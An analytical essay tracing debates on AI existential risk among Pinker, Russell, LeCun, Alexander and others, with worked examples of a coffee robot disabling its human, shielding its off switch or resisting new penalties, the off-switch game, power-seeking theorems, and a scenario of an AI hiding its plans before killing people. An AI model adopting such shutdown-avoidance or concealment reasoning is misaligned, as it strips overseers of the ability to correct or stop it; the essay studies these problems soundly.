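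Pinker could answer, correctly, that the safeguards did eventually come. Drivers, regulators and manufacturers learned from crashes, and the risk of death per mile fell enormously. They could learn because each crash killed only a few people, and others could study what had happened. The comparison therefore supports his optimism if AI failures also start small and grow gradually. The incidents of 2026, including the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, are some evidence that they do. Experience with table saws has little bearing on Wiener's worry, which was about a process that does its damage before anyone can step in.

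A system that plans also differs from a table saw in that it may look for ways around its guard if that would raise its score. The saw's designer has to think about careless hands, sawdust and worn parts, and can test for all of them. The designer of a planning system has to foresee strategies as well as accidents. This does not make safe design impossible, but the common sense of appliance makers is a poor guide to how much work it takes, because they never had to anticipate an appliance's strategies.

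### *Enlightenment Now* and the machine that misunderstands

Pinker's longest early treatment of the subject was in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which argues that reason, science and humanism have made life better. He repeated the argument about motives and then turned to what he called the value alignment problem. Its usual examples are machines that follow instructions with disastrous results. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and an AI told to make paperclips might use our bodies as material.

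He thought such stories refuted themselves, for two reasons. First, they assume that humans are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. This is the nobody-would-build-it claim, and Pinker added that the way to deal with the threat of a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one. Second, they assume that the AI is brilliant enough to rewire brains and transmute elements but too stupid to see what its instructions meant. He argued that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out from context what a speaker intends, so a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would not misread our instructions.

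Pinker's claim that clever machines will do what we meant fits badly with his argument that they will not seek power. That argument relies on goals being separate from intelligence, but the claim seems to need intelligence to supply a goal, namely serving the speaker's intention. Understanding an intention is plausibly part of intelligence, and a fraudster often understands perfectly what his victim wants. But wanting to carry out an intention is a motive, and by Pinker's own account motives have to come from somewhere else.

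Stuart Russell, whom Pinker had quoted in support, answered him in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell observed that Pinker seemed to accept the orthogonality thesis and yet found it inconceivable that a brilliant machine would cause havoc. Decision theory has handled conflicting goals from its early days, Russell wrote. The difficulty, he argued, is that the machine's goals do not include everything people care about, and nothing in the usual way of building AI makes a machine care about goals it does not have.

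A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a machine can run at any speed *s* from 0 to 10. At speed *s* it collects 6*s* units of energy and does *s*² units of damage to the neighborhood. Its owner cares about both:

$$U(s) = 6s - s^2$$

The owner's best speed is 3, which is worth 9. If the engineers give the machine only the first term, 6*s, it will run at 10, which is worth 60 − 100 = −40 to the owner. The machine may have a perfect model of the owner's formula, and could correctly answer 3 if asked which speed the owner would prefer. It would still run at 10, however intelligent it was, because that model plays no part in its objective.

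Russell did find something useful in Pinker's reaction. It does seem stupid for a machine to change the color of the sky as a side effect of another task while ignoring everyone's obvious distress. Russell thought it seems stupid to us because we care about other people's preferences and are aware that we do not fully know them. He proposed building machines with both features. They would aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn about them from what people do.

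Suppose the machine in the example aims at whatever its owner wants and assigns equal probability to the owner minding the damage and not minding it. Without more information, its best choice is a speed of 6, with an expected value of 18. If it can ask first, it will run at 10 or 3 depending on the answer, for an expected value of (60 + 9)/2 = 34.5, so it has a reason to ask. Such a machine would behave much as Pinker expects, and a more intelligent version would serve its owner better. But its good behavior comes from an objective that engineers chose, and Russell regarded designing such objectives for real people, whose preferences conflict and change, as unfinished research.

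Russell had two other replies. The first was that instrumental convergence does not depend on an alpha-male psychology. He applied the same reasoning to off switches, which became the main subject of his exchange with LeCun. His second reply was that the culture of safety in advanced societies, which Pinker trusted to deal with the risk, depends on people describing what could go wrong. He added that even nuclear power, with all its precautions, had Chernobyl and Fukushima.

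They also disagreed over a remark of Russell's that Pinker had quoted in *Enlightenment Now*. Russell had said that civil engineers do not talk about building bridges that do not fall down; they just call it building bridges. Pinker used the remark to describe how engineers already work, while Russell was saying how AI researchers ought to work. In 2020 they discussed their differences on a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, and neither persuaded the other.

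Russell and Pinker had meanwhile both written chapters for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of essays inspired by Wiener. Russell took his title, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", from Wiener's 1960 warning. The introduction to Pinker's chapter, "Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas", quotes a different statement by Wiener, that the danger to society comes not from the machine but "from what man makes of it". Samuel had approved of the same idea in 1981. It attributes the danger to human choices, so it is reassuring only if people choose well.

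### Intelligence as an elixir

From 2022, impressive new language models led Pinker to a different question, how capable such systems could become. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had been exchanging emails about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander, and the cognitive scientists Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter, among others. Part of their disagreement was that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

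In his contribution to Aaronson's blog, Pinker wrote that large neural networks had refuted people's intuitions about what such systems could do, "and I'll admit that they refuted mine". In the same sentence he warned against mistaking this for a path toward omniscience and omnipotence. He considered GPT-3 superb at extending a piece of text, the task its makers had given it, but he did not think this was the main purpose of human intelligence. He added that nobody should care whether the best self-driving car would also make a good babysitter, unless they think of intelligence as "some all-powerful elixir".

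A month later Aaronson asked Pinker whether it makes sense to speak of intelligence far beyond the human maximum. Pinker replied that he defends general intelligence as a measure of differences among people, but does not think we can learn anything about AI from it. In 2023 he continued the argument by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who already doubted that ever more intelligence would bring ever more power. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggested that long fights over IQ had primed people to see intelligence as a single scale that extends across species and to machines.

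Kelly had made much the same objection to Bostrom in 2017, and it has the same limit here, since even a narrow system can do harm. But it does help Pinker's 2015 argument about safeguards, which depended on people having time to notice trouble. They would have more time if every machine had to learn about the world through slow observation and experiment.

By 2023, Pinker had become sharper about his opponents. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as calling their discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He complained that they start with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from there, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This suspicion is reasonable, since a conclusion that depends on many likely steps can itself be unlikely. But whether the risk is negligible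 also depends on how probable each step is. If an argument for catastrophe has five steps, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, there is still a 17% chance that all five hold. Few people would ignore a risk of that size. To show that the risk is negligible, a critic has to say which steps are improbable and why.

### The open letter of September 2026

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, publicly challenged Pinker to a debate. He was angry about social media posts in which, he said, Pinker had called people like him paranoid and spread personal attacks on them. The notes to Shapira's podcast episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* list the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000.

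Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine *Quillette*. He wrote that formal debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers and reduces a complicated issue to two sides, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about winning over an audience. He apologized for any unintended offense and said that he had criticized ideas, not Alexander. But he stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximizer that uses our bodies as raw material. The letter's subtitle acknowledges that the dangers of AI are real, but adds that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

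Pinker also made concessions in the letter, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of an account by the technology news site The Decoder. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and recommended careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

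Set beside the 2015 essay, the changes are fairly specific:

| Question | Pinker in 2015 | Pinker in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate? | No | No |
| How fast is AI improving? | Slowly, with plenty of time to adjust | He had underestimated language models |
| Will developers be careful? | Yes, as makers of saws and cars are | Companies have been more reckless than he expected |
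| What will keep AI safe? | Roboticists' common sense | Safety engineering with independent oversight |
| Do malicious users matter much? | Possible in theory, but not pressing | Bioterrorism and cyberattacks are serious risks |
| Are the doom scenarios credible? | No, closer to the Y2K bug | No, most are preposterous |

His admission about language models was the least new of these, since he had made a similar one on Aaronson's blog in 2022. The admission about companies was a bigger change. In 2015 he had thought it bizarre to doubt that builders would take precautions, but in 2026 he wanted someone independent to check on them. He had moved from predicting that engineers would make AI safe to recommending that they do so under supervision. His new concern about bioterrorism is also hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that a lone villain would need a brilliant and loyal team, because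 an AI system could supply some of the missing expertise.

These revisions matter more to his case than he seems to acknowledge. In 2015 he answered concerns about misalignment by saying that progress would be slow and developers sensible. By 2026 he was less confident of both, but his verdict on the doom scenarios had not changed. It is consistent to think that reckless companies could cause terrible accidents but not human extinction, but anyone who thinks so needs a reason why the accidents would stop short of extinction, and the main reason can no longer be that developers are careful.

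### Alexander's reply and Pinker's answer

Alexander replied on his blog, agreeing that debates are bad for finding the truth, although he had proposed one. He then answered the letter's four arguments in order. The first was that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity, a charge Kelly had made earlier. Pinker argued instead that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

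Alexander answered that his argument relies only on the ordinary sense of intelligence. In that sense, he said, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass human beings. He conceded that progress will level off eventually, but said nobody had given a good reason to expect it to do so just below the human level. He reminded Pinker of their argument in 2022, when Marcus had shown that language models could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander had predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker had guessed that they would not. In 2023 Pinker had pointed out that a model could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and had written of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

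Alexander's forecasts were clearly better than Pinker's. His suggestion that Pinker found further progress implausible at every stage is a little unfair, given what Pinker had admitted in 2022, and because doubting exponential improvement is different from expecting no improvement. Still, Pinker had twice chosen examples of AI stupidity that later models overcame, and his 2015 claim that progress was slow fits the same pattern.

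Alexander also had evidence that placing intelligence on a single scale is more reasonable than it sounds. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and studies of rats, primates and birds show something similar. The same pattern seems to hold for AI. He cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. That might only be because newer models have had more of everything, including data, computing power and training. But the cause hardly matters to his argument, because developers intend to keep increasing all of these.

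Alexander mocked Pinker's objection by citing a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines can never be larger than humans, because size has many dimensions. A snake, for example, is longer than a person but not as tall. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any standard. The parody is a good reply to the claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, but it does not address Pinker's point about observation and experiment, or the question of goals. Even if Alexander won this part of the argument completely, he would have shown only that superintelligence is possible, not that it would be dangerous.

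Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), whose subtitle mentions the difference between "AI safety and AI doom". He began with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others had published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, Alexander and his co-authors' most likely year when they published the scenario, was about six weeks away. The second point is slightly misleading, because 2027 is when AI overtakes people in the scenario, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

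Pinker's older arguments do not work well against the ending he chose. The AI in it understands people well enough to wait until, in the words he quotes, "it looks like alignment was solved", and it does not misread anyone's instructions. It kills people because they impede its expansion, which does not require a lust for power. Someone who finds this ending preposterous has to object to other steps, such as how quickly the AI becomes so capable, how it keeps its plans hidden through years of testing, or why anyone would let it run so much of the world.

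## The 2019 exchange between Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell

Russell had a shorter and ruder argument with Yann LeCun in the comments under a Facebook post by LeCun in September 2019. LeCun had pioneered the neural networks that many computers use to recognize images, and had recently shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His post promoted an article in which he argued that machines have no drive to dominate. In his first reply to Russell, he argued instead that only stupid or incompetent engineers would leave out safeguards.

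### The article

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short opinion piece by Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. Zador and LeCun argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate, which went together among our violent primate ancestors. They wrote that intelligence alone no more creates a drive for domination "than horns do", and that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

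Zador and LeCun took some of their evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans are also intelligent but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Pinker had made nearly the same argument in 2015. Neither argument covers machines that seek power as a means to something else.

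The article already contained part of the engineering claim as well. Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence provides the means and not the goal, so in AI it "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They credited Isaac Asimov with seeing this when he proposed his First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Asimov's law is a guardrail that someone would have to build in, and many of his robot stories are about how his laws go wrong.

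Zador and LeCun expected people to turn AI into weapons, and they worried about lost jobs, inequality and "unknown unknowns". But they wrote that even if armies of superintelligent robots fought a world war, the robots would remain under human command.

### LeCun's five answers

The *AI Alignment Forum*, a website for research on AI safety, kept a lightly edited copy of the Facebook thread, titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A commenter named Elliot Olds objected first, writing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from making money. He said he had never seen LeCun answer this point directly.

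Russell then described his coffee robot as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in which an agent chooses actions that move it between states and earn rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance that a human will switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell said the robot would need no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this, and he called the point a simple mathematical observation.

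Bengio asked LeCun what he thought of this. LeCun gave five answers:

1. The robot's self-preservation instinct lasts only until it delivers the coffee, and after that people can switch it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent and very powerful machine open-ended objectives with no safeguard terms.
3. One would have to be rather incompetent not to have a way of adding new terms when unforeseen bad behavior appeared.
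4. Physics limits the power of any machine, and even a superintelligent one would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

LeCun's argument changes in his second answer. In the article, he had argued that a takeover was unlikely because machines have no drive to dominate, but now he argued that it was unlikely because nobody competent would omit the safeguards. His first answer had already implicitly conceded that the robot would have a self-preservation instinct while fetching the coffee, since he said the instinct would disappear on delivery.

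LeCun denied that he had ever misunderstood instrumental convergence. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He was still annoyed about a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article, which reported that he had told the BBC nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. Russell replied in the same article that a machine would have a reason to preserve itself even if nobody programmed it to, and that LeCun's denial of this was "simply and mathematically false".

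I would not call LeCun's Facebook reply a retraction, because his comment to the BBC was about drives that engineers would put in on purpose, and he could consistently accept that self-preservation might also arise as a means to an end. But in the article he had based much of his reassurance on the absence of a survival instinct. Once he accepted that a coffee robot could acquire a reason to survive, that was no longer enough, and his reassurance depended on the safeguards.

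### The coffee robot with numbers

Russell gave no figures, but invented ones can illustrate his disagreement with LeCun. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 0.05 chance that the human switches it off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. If it disables the human, its expected reward is 1. The gain is only 0.05, but the robot still disables the human because nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

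LeCun's remedy works in this MDP. If the engineers subtract a penalty *c* for disabling the human, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, so any penalty above 0.05 removes the incentive. With a penalty of 0.10, the robot gets 0.90 for disabling the human and 0.95 for leaving him alone. Russell's mathematical observation was true of the MDP he described, but engineers can change that MDP by adding such a penalty.

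Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. This risk works much like a penalty. If an attack fails one time in ten and the robot then loses its coffee, attacking is worth 0.90 and the robot should not attack. Unlike LeCun's penalty, though, this protection weakens as the robot becomes more capable. If its attacks fail only one time in a hundred, attacking is worth 0.99.

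Zador added that if the robot were omnipotent it could survive in countless gentler ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador had, in effect, suggested a second way for the robot to avoid shutdown, and LeCun's penalty does not cover it. Suppose that shielding the switch takes a little time and lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, while sending the human on a pointless errand would lower it by 0.02.

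| What the robot does | No safeguards | Penalty for disabling the human | Second penalty, for shielding the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disables the human | **1.00** | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shields the switch | 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.89 |
| Sends the human on an errand | 0.98 | 0.98 | **0.98** |

Each new penalty of 0.10 stops one trick, and the robot moves on to the next best one. It leaves the human alone only when every available way of avoiding shutdown carries a penalty of more than 0.05. Russell could grant that penalties work and still argue that designers have to anticipate every trick worth using, and that a more intelligent robot will probably think of more tricks than they do.

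LeCun could reply that engineers should penalize the robot whenever it lowers the chance of shutdown, rather than penalize individual tricks. That would be better, but such a penalty is harder to specify than it sounds. Making excellent coffee also lowers the chance that anyone will switch the robot off, and its owner does not want to discourage that.

His third answer, that engineers could add new terms later, helps if the first failure is small and the robot accepts the change. However, in the last column of the table the robot's expected value is 0.98, and a penalty for errands would lower it to 0.95. Judged by its present objective, the robot would gain 0.03 by preventing the engineers from adding the penalty. Being able to change a machine's goals is a safeguard only if the machine does not resist the change, and the off switch has the same problem.

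### Who would leave out the safeguards?

In the thread, LeCun replied to Russell that the dangerous behaviors were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He compared the worry to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people, which he agreed was true, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes. He later partly answered his own question by predicting that people would make mistakes with AI, as they had with other new technologies. He noted that early cars had no seat belts and early roads had no speed limits.

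Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee robot that could kill people without giving it priorities that ruled out killing. She asked why anyone would build machines that do not share our values, but she also said value alignment was not an easy research challenge. Richard Mallah, who worked on AI safety, answered that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

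Russell said that people build misaligned machines "all the time". He blamed what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and assume that the objective is fully known. His examples included social media systems that maximize clicks and photo-labeling software that minimizes its total number of errors. The second example refers to a 2015 incident in which Google's software labeled a photograph of two Black people as gorillas. A system that minimizes total errors counts an offensive mistake the same as a trivial one. Russell did not think researchers could solve this by working out the right values in advance and installing them, and he wrote that "we need to change the way we do AI".

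LeCun then said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He thought this showed that people notice bad effects and correct them. Russell said the example supported his own argument, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that was not very smart but very powerful.

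LeCun and Russell were both right about Facebook. The company deployed a bad objective despite employing many capable people, which is evidence against LeCun's suggestion that only stupid people do so. The episode is also evidence that a company can replace a bad objective after deployment, as Russell admitted when he said that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset it. But the recommendation software had no plan to keep its old objective, so the episode is a poor test of whether people could correct a machine that had one.

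LeCun also wrote that "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell answered with climate change, which many people regard as an existential or near-existential threat. He wrote that nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but they pursued profit and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else. He described companies as machines with one fixed objective, which is too simple, since people run them and disagree about what they should do. But LeCun had already undermined his own claim by citing a threat that nobody explicitly designed. Earlier in the thread, he said that laws sometimes fail to keep corporations and governments in line, and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI".

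Bengio thought the disagreement came down to whether people could handle misaligned values, which he said was not certain but reasonable to hope for. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell was not. The number was only illustrative, but people can share such an estimate and still disagree about what to do. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1% chance of it would amount to about 7.7 million expected deaths, given the 2019 population of 7.7 billion. Bengio also worried that foolish or power-hungry people could do great harm with AI that was far from superintelligent.

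Bengio also questioned LeCun's suggestion that if an AI could foil our attempts to set its objectives, equally powerful AI systems could set them for us. LeCun compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images or other data and a second, the discriminator, judges them. Bengio, who had helped invent these networks, pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a fixed discriminator fails because it ends up producing a single kind of output. A machine trained against an AI that judged its morals might exploit the judge's mistakes in the same way. Bengio regarded this as a research problem and said research problems did not frighten him, though he understood why some people were concerned.

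### What each side had granted

Toward the end, LeCun proposed several points that he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. It should also be easy to train the minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents teach children. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that had a bad objective nobody could modify and was powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence.

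| Participant | What they granted | What they still maintained |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Designing good objectives is hard, and there will be mistakes | An accidental existential threat is unlikely, and machines will be much easier to control than people |
| Zador | Value alignment is important and unsolved | Talk of killer robots distracts from more serious problems |
| Rossi | Value alignment is a research challenge | Combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning can help to solve it |
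| Bengio | We have much more control over machines than over people, and dangerous ones are not coming tomorrow | Smarter and more powerful systems could exploit our mistakes and leave little time to react |
| Russell | People can sometimes correct a bad objective, as Facebook did | Building ever more capable machines with fixed objectives is the wrong plan |

LeCun and Zador had conceded more than the title of their article suggested, though Rossi had raised the need for research before either of them did. By the end, nobody was relying on the argument that machines lack a drive to dominate. LeCun added that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. He said that engineers trained the systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to any objective. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, they were arguing about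 "the sex of angels". Russell replied that if future systems had the wrong objectives, getting better at achieving them would be a problem, and that people could see this without knowing how the systems would improve.

### Russell's remedy: the off-switch game

In the thread, Bengio praised Russell's alternative, a machine that is uncertain about what people want, which Russell also described in his answer to Pinker. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, had already studied how such a robot would treat its off switch. The paper cited a 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert, presumably LeCun, as an example of the opposing view that an AI would not resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to preserve itself.

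In the game, the robot is considering some action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, it can switch itself off, or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The expected values are:

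- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting for a well-informed human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot waits, because the human will stop it in exactly the cases where stopping it is worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the robot's incentive to wait as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where *U* is the action's value to the human, *π(U)* is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E stands for the expected value. In the example, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4. They proved that with a rational human Δ is never negative, and that it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

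The coffee robot treats the human as a random event, like lightning, that might interrupt its work. The robot in the off-switch game treats the human's decision as evidence about what it should be doing, so it has no reason to disable the human, shield the switch or invent an errand. Engineers therefore do not have to list these tricks and penalize each one, which is a big advantage.

Earlier researchers had tried to get the same result by adjusting a robot's rewards. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. For example, if engineers give the coffee robot a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee and also 1 for being off, it has no reason to stop a human from pressing the switch, but it also has no reason to fetch the coffee rather than switch itself off.

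The off-switch game has its own weak points. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, then acting immediately is worth 10 and so is waiting for a human who never makes mistakes, so the robot gains nothing by asking. If the human wrongly stops it even 1% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.9 and the robot bypasses her.

The less certain the robot is that its action is good, the more mistakes it can tolerate from the human and still defer. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then waiting in the original example is worth 8 × (1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This is more than the 4 that acting is worth as long as *e* is below one third. If the robot learns more and becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it defers only to a human who is wrong less than about 2%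 of the time.

That may be what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. Problems arise when the robot is confident but wrong, for instance because its engineers gave it a poor model of how people's choices reflect their preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such mistakes to future work.

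Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want is not much use. "The Off-Switch Game" found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot easier to correct but less valuable, and that the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper also assumed that the robot could learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what she wanted, and then decide for itself.

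*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The game therefore applies more widely, but someone still has to make a real machine's beliefs about people accurate.

Russell agreed with LeCun that people should design safe objectives, but disagreed about what kind of objective to use and whether ordinary practice would produce it. LeCun wanted to put safeguards into the objective and correct it as problems appeared, while Russell wanted the uncertainty built in from the start. LeCun later developed his approach into a design for objective-driven AI.

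### What Turner and colleagues proved

The thread left open how many objectives reward avoiding shutdown. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was already trying to answer this mathematically when the thread appeared. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They cited the *Scientific American* article and the Facebook thread when mentioning the possibility that fears of such behavior come from treating machines like people.

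For example, suppose an agent can go left and shut down for good, or go right into a room where it can stay in either of two places, A and B. Shutdown, A and B each give a different reward at every step, say 0, 1 or 2. An agent that cares about its average reward in the long run chooses whichever gives 2. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown gets the 2 in only two of them, so going right is best in the other four. If the agent could stay in any of 99 places instead of two, shutdown would be best for only 1% of the assignments.

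Turner and colleagues proved more general versions of this result. For any reward function, they considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the long-run outcomes available in one direction include a copy of those available in another, at least as many shuffles favor the first direction as favor the second. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them are very different from Pac-Man's actual scoring.

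They also gave a definition of power. The power of a state *s* is roughly how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *V*\* is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from *s*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one random draw, and a place in the two-place room has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the better of two draws.

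This supports Russell's main point that avoiding shutdown requires no survival instinct, but the proof assumes an agent that behaves optimally in an environment with finitely many states that it can fully observe. The shutdown result further assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned behavior is rarely optimal, that many real tasks are only partly observable, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also gave an example in which the move that gains more power is the best one only a third of the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, later extended the approach to agents that are not optimal.

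When Turner and colleagues say "most", they count every shuffle of the rewards equally. This is the assumption that matters most for LeCun's argument, because engineers do not choose objectives by shuffling. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, made this one of his five objections, arguing that a result which ignores designers' choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. He also objected that a threat with an easy technical fix is not much of a threat, and that an agent will not necessarily pursue something by any means just because it is useful. He wrote that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

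Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show that good objectives are hard to find, and Turner and colleagues had said only that they "may" be. But LeCun had not shown that they were easy to find, and the fork example suggests why rewarding shutdown most highly is not enough. If the engineers do that, the agent will go left and shut down immediately. They want an agent that works until someone tells it to stop and then stops willingly.

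Turner later reviewed the Facebook thread and found the whole debate confused, although he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. He noted that even if evolution produces survival instincts, it does not follow that machines which never evolved will lack them. He also thought LeCun had made too much of orangutans, whose lack of domination LeCun had cited as evidence that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. Turner replied that orangutans may have a kind of mind that engineers would find hard to reproduce. He allowed that orangutans could support a better argument, since they suggest that an intelligent creature need not seek power, and engineers will be trying to build machines that do not.

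His main complaint applied to both sides. He thought they should have specified an environment, stated their beliefs about which objectives a machine was likely to have, and then argued about how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that a machine would learn to do it. Instead, Russell described one objective that leads to disaster, and LeCun answered that nobody would choose it.

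Turner also came to criticize his own paper. He decided it was a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the system it trains. Rewards change a system during training, but the finished system may pursue something else, or nothing. The same criticism applies to Russell's and LeCun's arguments on Facebook. Russell assumed a robot that pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down, and LeCun's safeguards work only if the trained machine pursues the terms that engineers add.

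## LeCun's design for safe AI: objectives and guardrails

In 2019 LeCun complained that people were arguing about autonomous machines before anyone had the beginnings of a design for one. Three years later he proposed a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). The machine would predict the results of its possible actions and take the ones it predicts will best meet its objectives. He later called this objective-driven AI and argued that built-in guardrails would keep it safe.

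Most of the paper is about making machines more capable. LeCun presented it as a vision, with almost all of its ideas drawn from earlier work. He mentioned safety guardrails only in passing, but he did say where in the machine they would go, which makes his claim much easier to examine than his earlier comparison with car brakes.

### How the machine chooses an action

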